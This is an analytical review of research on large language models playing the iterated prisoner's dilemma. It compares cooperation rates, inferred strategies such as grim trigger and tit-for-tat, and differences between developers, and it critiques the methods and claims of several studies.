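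GPT-3.5's gradual climb partly reflects random variation in its answers. When Fontana and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1, the model's curve also became S-shaped, although the overall trend hardly changed.

The payoffs don't explain a threshold like Llama 2's, so it has to come from the model. A cautious player might keep cooperating with a mostly cooperative opponent for fear of retaliation, but it could test for retaliation by defecting five times in a row. An opponent with α = 0.9 would cooperate in at least four of those rounds 92% of the time, while tit-for-tat would cooperate only in the first. The test loses 9 points if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. If the opponent is random, defecting for the remaining 95 rounds earns about 180 points more than cooperating would.

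### From moves to strategies

Response curves show how much a model cooperates but not which rule it follows. To identify the rule, Fontana and colleagues used strategy-frequency estimation, a method economists developed for experiments on people. The researcher lists candidate strategies, replays each recorded game, and works out what each candidate would have done in every round. Players sometimes make mistakes, so the method allows for a small probability γ of departing from the rule in any round. If a strategy matches m of a player's moves and fails to match n, its likelihood is (1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

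For example, in a ten-round game, the opponent might defect only in round 3 and the player only in round 4. Tit-for-tat matches all ten of the player's moves, always cooperate matches nine, and grim trigger matches four. With γ at 0.1, their likelihoods are about 0.35, about 0.04 and less than one in a million. Tit-for-tat is therefore nine times as likely as always cooperate to have produced this game, and grim trigger is practically ruled out.

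The last step with many games is to find the value of γ and the mix of strategies that make all the games most likely. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, uses this standard version, in which the strategies' shares add up to one. Fontana and colleagues instead scored each strategy from 0 to 1 in each game and averaged the scores, and these averages need not add up to one. A high average for grim trigger therefore means that the model's moves resemble that strategy, not that the model played it in that share of games.

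Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 most resembled the grim trigger strategy when α was low and the always-cooperate strategy when α was above about 0.6. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger at every value of α. No other candidate strategy fitted well.

Llama 2 may be following a single rule rather than switching between two strategies. For example, if it cooperated as long as the opponent had cooperated in at least two thirds of rounds, its play would look like grim trigger against a hostile opponent and like always cooperate against a friendly one. The list of candidate strategies included no such rule. *Playing Against the Machine* shows the same problem. The estimated share of tit-for-tat in GPT-5.2's play was 90% when people could not chat with it, 47% when they could chat before the first round, and 64% when they could chat before every round. The paper attributes this variation to differences in how people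 played, not to a change in the model's strategy.

The method also requires some defections, because the strategies that open with cooperation look alike until a player defects. When people could chat with GPT-5.2, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Random opponents are better for this because they defect often and without provocation, except at α = 1.

### Is Llama 3 exploitative or unforgiving?

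A grim trigger player would produce much the same curve as Llama 3, although Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative. A grim trigger player cooperates in round t only if the opponent has cooperated in all t − 1 earlier rounds. If the opponent cooperates with probability α in each round, the chance of this is α^(t − 1). Over 100 rounds, the expected number of rounds in which the player cooperates is (1 − α^100)/(1 − α), which is about 10 at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the player cooperates in all 100.

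The table compares Llama 3's cooperation rate with the rates that four scripts would have on average over 100 rounds.

| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 41% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50% | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 2% | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | under 30% | under 30% | under 30% | nearly 100% |

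Llama 3's jump in cooperation at α = 1 is what to expect from a player that never forgives a defection. It would be harder to explain if the model were weighing how friendly its opponent is, since 0.9 is already very friendly. The ten-round window hid older defections from Llama 3, which should have softened the effect. A player that defected only when the last ten rounds included a defection by its opponent would have cooperated in about 38% of rounds at α = 0.9. Llama 3 cooperated less than that, perhaps because its own recent defections were still in the log and it continued the pattern.

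Llama 3 cooperated with the constant cooperator, the easiest opponent to exploit, and gave up almost 200 points by doing so. This counts against calling it "exploitative", which suggests that it defects because it has noticed that it can get away with it. But an exploiter that waits for the opponent's first defection before defecting itself would also cooperate there, and would make the same moves as grim trigger against every other random opponent. These games can't distinguish the two strategies because a random opponent never responds to a defection. Games against a tit-for-tat opponent that sometimes defects by accident could. A grim trigger player would keep defecting while the opponent punished it, whereas an exploiter would find that defection no longer improved its score and return to cooperation.

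Llama 3's high troublemaking score is also inconclusive, because the measure counts a defection as unprovoked if the opponent cooperated in the previous round. Grim trigger never defects first, but it would score about 90% at α = 0.9 because it keeps punishing a defection from many rounds earlier.

### Are the models nicer than humans?

No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once at any value of α. Against hostile opponents, all three retaliated often and seldom forgave, though this pattern was weaker in GPT-3.5. As α rose above 0.5, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving, and both were especially slow to retaliate when α was above 0.7. Fontana and colleagues note that the most successful strategies, such as tit-for-tat, combine all three traits. But tit-for-tat does poorly against random opponents. At α = 0.5, it averages 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 for constant defection,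 so the models lost nothing in these games by not combining the traits.

Niceness (never defecting first) is also much easier to achieve against some opponents than others. Against a 50/50 opponent, even a player who tosses a coin would count as nice in two thirds of games, provided that it is not penalized when both players first defect in the same round. Niceness is hardest to achieve against an opponent that always cooperates, because the player must go all 100 rounds without defecting. All three models did so in at least half of their games, which is better evidence of niceness than their scores against hostile opponents.

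The title of the study, *Nicer Than Humans*, makes a stronger claim. The study had no human participants and instead draws its comparison from published experiments, including Dal Bó and Fréchette's from 2011, in which people played other people who could reward cooperation and punish defection. Fontana and colleagues treat a high α as a setting that favours cooperation, like the long games and high rewards that make people cooperate more. But long games and high rewards make cooperation more profitable for people, who may cooperate simply for the money. The higher α is, the more points the model gives up by cooperating, reaching 1.9 per round at α = 0.9.

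The comparison with people is even weaker for hostile opponents. Fontana and colleagues count the models as more cooperative than people in these games because the models resembled grim trigger, while people tend to play always defect when conditions discourage cooperation. At α = 0.3, a grim trigger player cooperates in an average of 1.4 rounds out of 100 before defecting for good, so grim trigger differs from always defect in little more than the first round.

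Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated with opponents that mostly cooperated, even though defecting would have earned them more. People might do the same against an opponent that defects at random. Only an experiment that gave human players the same opponents and instructions could show whether the models are more cooperative than people.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used a more closely matched human baseline, although their models played other model agents. They gave five small open models the payoffs and colour labels from a 100-round experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. With a fixed partner, four of the models cooperated more than people did, but Microsoft's Phi cooperated in only 28% of rounds. Qwen cooperated in every round, but it may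 just have been picking the first option, since the prompt always listed cooperation first.

### Mixtral's two ways of playing

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) reports a similar test on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The model played 250 games of up to 50 rounds, at a temperature of 0.1, against opponents with a set probability of defecting. The prompt and the payoffs (7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars) came from Phelps and Russell's work.

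Under these payoffs, defecting earns 3 − α dollars more per round than cooperating. Cooperating therefore always costs money, but it costs less as the opponent becomes friendlier, whereas in the games with Llama and GPT-3.5 it costs more. Mixtral's curve nevertheless had a similar shape, with its defection rising as the opponent defected more and levelling off once the opponent defected about 40% of the time. Perhaps these models respond mainly to how friendly the opponent has been and little to what cooperation costs them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

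The smooth curve fitted the individual games only moderately well (R² = 0.73). When the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, the games fell into two groups. Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in one group and about 90% in the other. Chojnacki traces this split to the first few rounds. Mixtral usually opened by defecting, then switched to cooperation if the opponent happened to be cooperating, but mostly kept defecting if the opponent defected early.

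That cannot fully explain the split between games, because it also appeared when the opponent never defected. In those games, Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in some and about 80% in others, even though the instructions and the opponent's moves were identical. Only the slight randomness in Mixtral's own answers could have made the games differ. If the log included Mixtral's own moves, one early defection would have changed every later prompt, and the model may have continued the pattern it seemed to see in its earlier moves. Some of the games were also short, so a few moves could change the rate considerably. A win-stay, lose-shift script showed no such split against the same opponent.

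An average over these games could easily be near 50%, even though Mixtral seldom played at that rate. The curves for the other models are averages over 100 games and could hide similar differences. In more than half of its games at α = 1, GPT-3.5 never defected, yet its average fell short of full cooperation, so its games must have differed from one another. The middle of Llama 2's curve could also be a mixture of games in which it mostly cooperated and games in which it mostly defected.

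### Newer models

The closest recent experiments test only three values of α. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) covers DeepSeek V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All four played 30 ten-round games per condition, against opponents that always defect (α = 0), cooperate at random half the time (α = 0.5), always cooperate (α = 1) or play tit-for-tat. A threshold like Llama 2's, between 0.6 and 0.7, would fall between the tested values, and ten rounds would be too few to show a drift that takes 50.

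GPT-5.2's games against people suggest that at least one newer model plays differently. In the version without chat, it opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games and mostly resembled tit-for-tat, which none of the three older models did. A true tit-for-tat player facing a random opponent would cooperate at almost exactly the opponent's rate, with no threshold. But human partners respond to its moves, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to reciprocate and might play differently against an opponent that ignores them.

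*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives an example opposite to Llama 3's behaviour at α = 1. In round 14 of a 30-round game against an unconditional cooperator, the paper measured how likely the model was to identify its opponent correctly, and how likely it was to defect, after each sentence of its reasoning. The probability of defecting rose sharply once the model had settled on the right answer. This is one round of one game, but it is what we would expect to see if the model were exploiting its partner, defecting because it had worked out that the partner would cooperate regardless.

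## Many models against a library of fixed strategies

A test of three or four models cannot show whether a style of play belongs to one model, its developer or a generation of models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma against 13 fixed strategies. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes much of this range to the developer and sorts the models into types such as "strict reciprocator" and "grudge-holder". The models clearly differ, but the types are much less certain because they are based on cooperation rates averaged over opponents that behave very differently.

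### The games and the opponents

The prompt followed Akata and colleagues' format. It described the payoffs in sentences, used neutral letters for the two options, listed every earlier round and gave the game's length as ten rounds. The example prompt does not give the model a goal. The temperature was 1, so a model could play the same game differently each time.

Nine of the 13 scripts are familiar: always cooperate, always defect, a 50/50 random player, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, gradual, and the ordinary, generous and suspicious versions of tit-for-tat. The other four are these:

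- Mirror copies the model's last move.
- Anti-mirror does the opposite of the model's last move.
- Reverse tit-for-tat opens with a defection, then also does the opposite of the model's last move.
- Soft majority cooperates if the model has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far.

Constant defection is the best reply to five of the 13 strategies: always cooperate, always defect, the random player, anti-mirror and reverse tit-for-tat. The other eight mostly reward cooperation until the game is nearly over. At the standard payoffs, a purely selfish player who knew every opponent's strategy would cooperate in roughly half of all rounds, which is less than a cooperation rate of 70% but much more than a rate near zero.

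Affonso tested two groups of models. Sixteen cheaper ones played the scripts, one another and copies of themselves, with five trials of each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the scripts, once per combination, so each of their results comes from a single sequence of moves.

The headline numbers are cooperation rates averaged over ten "cooperation games", though the main figure presents them as rates in the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The others include public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and a game about splitting a restaurant bill. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then earn 7 points each every two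 rounds, compared with 6 from steady cooperation, so constant cooperation no longer earns the pair the most points.

The paper reports 51,906 trials, but its stated design should have produced about 57,860 across the two groups of models. Its per-model counts add up to the reported total, with 47,969 trials for the cheaper group (about 6,600 fewer than planned) and 3,937 for the frontier group (about 640 more). The nine frontier models should all have played the same set of cooperation games, but the number they played ranges from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Some of the differences between these models may therefore come from which games and opponents they got.

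### Developers and generations

The table gives each model's cooperation rate over the ten games. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before it answers.

| Developer | Cheaper models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; Haiku 4.5 Thinking: 39.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
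| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.5 Flash Thinking: 26.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4%; Ministral 14B: 37.5%; DeepSeek R1: 36.6%; DeepSeek V3: 31.0%; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% | |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's Flash models became much more so. The Google comparison is cleaner because it stays within one product line. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold, from 50.3% to 6.3%. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall for OpenAI, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model. Defection nearly doubled between the two Mini versions, from 49.7% to 93.7%, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company making that switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently".

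Neither trend holds among the larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 reversed most of that drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Model size within a generation also seems to matter. Under the same design, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5 Nano. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a benchmark in which more than 100 models played one another in about 10,000 games, also found that smaller models tended to defect more than larger ones in the same series. Google's Gemini 3 models are an exception, since Flash and Pro cooperated equally often.

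Affonso reports that a model's developer accounts for more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation, but cites a table of developer averages and ranges that cannot establish this. In a rough check using the rates above, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between them, but sorting the 25 models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the frontier group from the cheaper group accounts for 36%. The frontier models are larger and also played only against scripts, so it is impossible to tell from these data which of these differences matters.

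Comparisons are fairest between models in the same group. Among the nine frontier models, each of the four Claude models cooperated at least 12 points more than any of the other five. Among the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came fourth, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The evidence that Claude models are unusually cooperative is therefore limited to the larger models.

Affonso sees the 30-point gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. Part of the gap comes from their opponents, because Haiku also faced other cheap models, many of which mostly defected. Haiku's opponents cooperated in 50% of the first nine rounds, while Opus 4.6's cooperated in 72%. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus 4.6's, and had responded to each move at its usual rates, it would have cooperated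 in about 52% of rounds. This correction is rough, because some opponents defected in response to Haiku's own defections.

These results look very different from those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, who in 2025 found Gemini models exploitative and OpenAI's models cooperative to their own detriment. 404 Media reported that finding under the headline *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. Affonso's older small models fit this pattern, with GPT-4o Mini at 50% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 8%. The order reverses only with the newest small models, GPT-5 Mini at 6% and Gemini 3 Flash at 57%. The studies also differ in that Payne and Alloui-Cros ended games with a stopping probability, which can make cooperation rational, while Affonso announced the last round.

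Other recent studies of several models also find that models differ, but they don't settle which are more cooperative. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and report substantial differences between the models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* covers models of the same generations as Affonso's: GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. I would not assume that any of these rates hold for a later release, because cooperation changed so much between neighbouring versions.

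### The final round and the mix of opponents

Affonso also compared cooperation round by round. The table shows five models from that comparison. The first two rows are benchmarks, calculated as the cooperation rates tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have against the 13 scripts, assuming that scripts with no stated opening move start by cooperating.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
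| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 100% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Grim trigger (calculated) | 100% | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell by 29 percentage points between rounds 1 and 2. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both have fallen by 27 points, because three scripts always open with a defection and the random player does so half the time. Grim trigger would have ended at 62% cooperation, even though its rule takes no account of when the game ends. These benchmarks are approximate because the models' rates also include games other than the prisoner's dilemma, but they are close enough to show that a decline over the first nine rounds need not mean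 that a model became less willing to cooperate.

The change from round 9 to round 10 is much better evidence, because the opponents are the same in both rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from 54.1% to zero and GPT-4.1's from 47.1% to 1.5%, so both evidently responded to the last round. Opus 4.6's cooperation did not drop. Sonnet 4.5's fell by almost half, an exception to the paper's summary that Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57% cooperation to the end.

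Most of Opus 4.6's defections in round 10, where it cooperated 57% of the time, were probably against opponents that had just defected. Over the whole game, it cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after an opponent cooperated and in 4.5% after an opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 56.9% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, which is plausible for this set of scripts.

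Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates to build a reputation and then exploits it. He allows that the Claude models may instead not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. But defecting in round 10 doesn't require that reasoning. Cooperating in that round loses 1 or 2 points at the standard payoffs. The example prompt contains no instruction to maximise the score, so giving up those points is not a mistake. A prompt with an explicit goal would be a better test of the two explanations. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale.

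"Exploits" is also a strong word for Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round 10. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat or grim trigger. A model looking for partners to exploit would have defected against an unconditional cooperator long before round 10.

### Four types of player

To classify the models, Affonso calculated how often each one cooperated in the round right after its opponent had cooperated and in the round right after its opponent had defected. He calls the second rate forgiveness. The table shows the models that best illustrate each type.

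| Type | Model | After cooperation | After defection | Rounds after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 |
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 222 |
| Strict reciprocator | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 243 |
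| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 2,531 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 |
| Unconditional defector | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 4,041 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 |

Eight of the 25 models fit none of these types. The supplement classes them as "moderate" or "weak" reciprocators, which respond to their opponents in the same direction as the strict ones but less strongly.

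Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders both cooperate in more than 60% of rounds after cooperation. They differ in how often they cooperate after defection, with grudge-holders below a 3% cutoff and strict reciprocators above it. GPT-4.1's rate is 1.5%, but the paper labels it a strict reciprocator. For the frontier models, which side of the cutoff a model falls on also depends on only a few moves. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the moves are not independent, since several could come from one game.

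Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger. Neither strategy ever cooperates right after an opponent's defection, so a cooperation rate near zero there fits both. The rate after an opponent's cooperation helps a little more in telling them apart. Against the 13 scripts, tit-for-tat would return every cooperative move, and grim trigger about 81% of them. Defecting in the last round would lower these rates to about 89% for tit-for-tat and 72% for grim trigger. Gemini 3 Pro tended to defect in the last round, and its rate of 77.5% lies between those two figures.

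Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections also exaggerate its difference from Claude. If about two thirds of its opponents cooperated in round 9, as they did on average over the first nine rounds, it returned cooperation about 87% of the time before the last round. That is much closer to Opus 4.6's 92.8%.

The evidence on Gemini 3 Flash is stronger. It was clearly less likely to cooperate straight after a defection than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the same group. It did so after about 6 of 1,875 defections, compared with about 120 of 2,370 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the pooled rates don't show whether Gemini 3 Flash held a grudge, because they leave out what it did once the opponent had gone back to cooperating.

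The paper says the strict reciprocators' forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent one defection from locking both players into mutual punishment. That is optimistic for a ten-round game. At its rate of 4.5%, Opus 4.6 has about a 31% chance of cooperating even once in eight rounds against an opponent that keeps defecting.

GPT-5 Nano was in effect an unconditional defector, almost never cooperating with any opponent. GPT-5 Mini responded to its opponents, but only weakly, cooperating almost four times as often after an opponent cooperated as after one defected. Constant defection is the equilibrium of a game with a known last round, but against tit-for-tat it earns less than half of the available points.

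Llama 3.3 70B behaved most strangely, cooperating more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. Affonso writes that no known rule of thumb would lead a player to do this, but a noisy form of win-stay, lose-shift could. Llama usually defected, and a player following that rule defects again if its opponent cooperated but switches to cooperation if both defected. Splitting Llama's two cooperation rates by its own previous move would test this explanation.

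Two features of the method might also have produced Llama's pattern. Pooling can create a false relationship if Llama cooperated more in later rounds, when more of its opponents had started defecting. According to the supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, although the example prompt keeps it fixed. If the letters did change while the log kept the old ones, the record of play would have been misleading.

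Affonso warns that an opponent could exploit Llama by defecting to make it cooperate. At the standard payoffs, a constant defector would earn about 1.9 points a round from a player that cooperates 22.2% of the time. That is more than the opponent would earn by cooperating with Llama, but well below the 3 points from mutual cooperation, so Llama is not very exploitable in the usual sense.

Results for each opponent would resolve much of this, but the paper provides them only as a heat map for the standard prisoner's dilemma. According to its caption, the frontier Claude models cooperated in 100% of rounds with the unconditional cooperator and far less with the constant defector. According to the paper, the public dataset records the opponent and the moves in every trial. Other researchers could therefore distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger by counting how often a model cooperates with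 an opponent that defected earlier but cooperated in the last round.

### A tournament with 240 classical strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a far larger set of opponents: 240 strategies from Axelrod's tournaments and later research. The games had the standard payoffs and either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pairing played 20 times with different random seeds. The prompt used the words "cooperate" and "defect", and the researchers chose it from several versions because it gave the most consistent results. They do not name the models they tested, so readers cannot compare the results with those for a particular developer or model generation.

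Singh and colleagues conclude that language models do at least as well as the best classical strategies. Their evidence includes the number of wins, which is a poor measure of success in this game. No opponent can outscore a player that always defects in a match, but that player may earn few points overall. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any single opponent.

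The researchers present the results by opponent mostly in graphs. In the text, they report that the models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against hostile ones. The models' wins grew more slowly against strategies that adapt. This pattern of cooperation and defection is roughly what a reciprocating player would produce, but it doesn't show whether the models could tell an unconditional cooperator from one that would retaliate.

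The paper also describes the models as nice, quick to retaliate and generous, but its table of these traits lists only classical strategies, not the models. Some entries in the table cannot be right. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat scores 0% for retaliation and 100% for forgiveness, but it copies every defection, so under the paper's definitions it should score the reverse.

In one of the study's tests, the opponent changes strategy in the middle of the game. Ten people played under the same conditions. The table gives the results.

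| | Rounds to recover after the switch | Cooperation after the switch | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |

On these figures, the models adapted faster and cooperated more than people. According to the abstract, they matched or beat people at adapting, but according to the introduction they were slower, and according to the discussion of the table people cooperated more. In the condition without a switch, the models cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and earned 4.25, but at the standard payoffs, a player with that cooperation rate can average at most 3.37 points a round, even if its opponent always cooperates. The payoff column must use a different scale, cover different rounds, or contain errors.

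"Recovery" is also an odd measure of adaptation. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then gradually rose again. If the new opponent kept defecting whatever the models did, the right response was to stop cooperating permanently, so a fast recovery would be a failure to adapt. Singh and colleagues interpret the rise as the models slowly finding a balanced response.

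The opposite switch, from defection to cooperation, would be more informative. If an opponent defects for 25 rounds and then cooperates for 25, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation one round after the switch and grim trigger never does. The researchers included such a switch in one of their graphs but do not discuss what the models did.

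## Asking models for their whole strategy

A scripted opponent shows only how a model behaves in the situations the script creates. For example, GPT-4 played ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator, so it never had a defection to punish or forgive. Pal and colleagues instead told a model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move, repeating this for every possible outcome. The answers make up a complete memory-1 strategy, so the researchers could calculate how it would fare against any opponent.

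### Five questions, fifty times each

The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all since replaced by newer models. The prompt called the moves L and R, used the standard payoffs, and gave the length of the interaction as "several rounds". It defined the final reward as the total points but did not tell the model to maximise it. The model had to answer with one letter.

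The researchers asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four outcomes. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| | First round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
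| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Claude and GPT-4o match their labeled strategies exactly, but the other models' labels are approximate. Gemini returned to cooperation after mutual defection in 42% of its answers, which is slightly closer to grim trigger (0%) than to win-stay, lose-shift (100%).

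Llama ran at a temperature of zero, so its percentages between 0% and 100% probably mean that the two letters were almost tied and that tiny numerical differences between runs decided the result. Treating 26% as Llama's chance of forgiving an exploiter in any given round is therefore an assumption.

### Equilibrium, partner and rival strategies

Two memory-1 strategies are enough to work out a whole match. The opening probabilities give the chance of each of the four outcomes in round 1. The other probabilities give the chance of moving from any outcome to any other in the next round. With a stopping probability w, the average payoff per round is

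w · v · (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹ · g

where v lists the chances of the four outcomes in round 1, M is the table of chances of moving between them, I is the identity matrix, and g lists the payoffs. The inverse adds up all the rounds, weighting each one by the chance that the game lasts that long. For a game that never ends (w = 0), Pal and colleagues used the long-run average instead.

They then sorted the strategies into three overlapping classes:

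- A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it would.
- A partner is a Nash equilibrium that also cooperates fully with a copy of itself.
- A rival never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is.

The always-defect strategy is a rival and an equilibrium but not a partner. The always-cooperate strategy is none of the three, because any defector earns more against it than a copy of it would. There are infinitely many possible opponents, but for each memory-1 strategy, the researchers needed to check only the 32 whose five probabilities are all 0 or 1.

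In a game that never ends, all five models had partner strategies, and GPT-4o's was also a rival strategy. When the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still equilibria, and none was a rival strategy.

### How exploitable is Forgiver?

Claude's classification changes because of one weakness. Forgiver alternates between cooperation and defection against a constant defector, so the defector earns alternately 5 and 1. In an endless game this averages 3, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation, so the defector gains nothing by defecting.

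If the game can stop, the defector benefits from taking its 5 points first. It finishes level with a steady cooperator if the game stops after an even number of rounds, and 2 points ahead if it stops after an odd number. If the stopping probability is w, the defector averages (6 − w)/(2 − w) points per round, which is about 3.01 when w is 1%. That is enough to fail the test for an equilibrium, although the defector gains only about one point over a game that lasts 100 rounds on average. Claude would lose about 250 points over a game of that length.

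The next table shows the same calculation for all five strategies, with a 1% stopping probability and a constant defector as the opponent. Mutual cooperation would give each player a payoff of 3.

| | Defector's points per round | Model's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 3.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1.04 | 0.99 |

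Llama was the only model that sometimes cooperated right after being exploited, yet it is less exploitable than Claude or GPT-5. Claude and GPT-5 always punish an exploiter for one round and then always return to cooperation. Llama does neither consistently, and it ends up cooperating with the defector slightly less often. Ranking the models only by their move right after a defection would therefore wrongly make Llama look more exploitable than the other two.

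Gemini's strategy fails the equilibrium test because it is too suspicious. It opens with a defection 18% of the time, so two copies of it earn an average of only 2.96 against each other. Claude's strategy, which always opens with cooperation, would earn 2.98 against it. A strategy can therefore fail the test either because it rewards defectors or because a more cooperative player would do slightly better against it than its own copy does.

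Pal and colleagues also drew a million memory-1 opponents at random and counted how many would earn more against each strategy than a copy of that strategy would. For Claude's baseline strategy, the share was 2% at a stopping probability of 1%, 22% at 10%, 50% at 20% and practically 100% at 50%. For Gemini's, it was below 0.01% at a stopping probability of 1%.

### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

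A sensible player should become less forgiving as the stopping probability rises, because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to restore cooperation. To test this, the researchers added a line to the prompt stating a stopping probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

Claude's answers did not change. It still played Forgiver at a 50% stopping probability, where a constant defector would earn 3.67 points a round against it. GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction. Its cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from 86% at the lowest stopping probability to 18% at the highest, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100% to 64%. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation.

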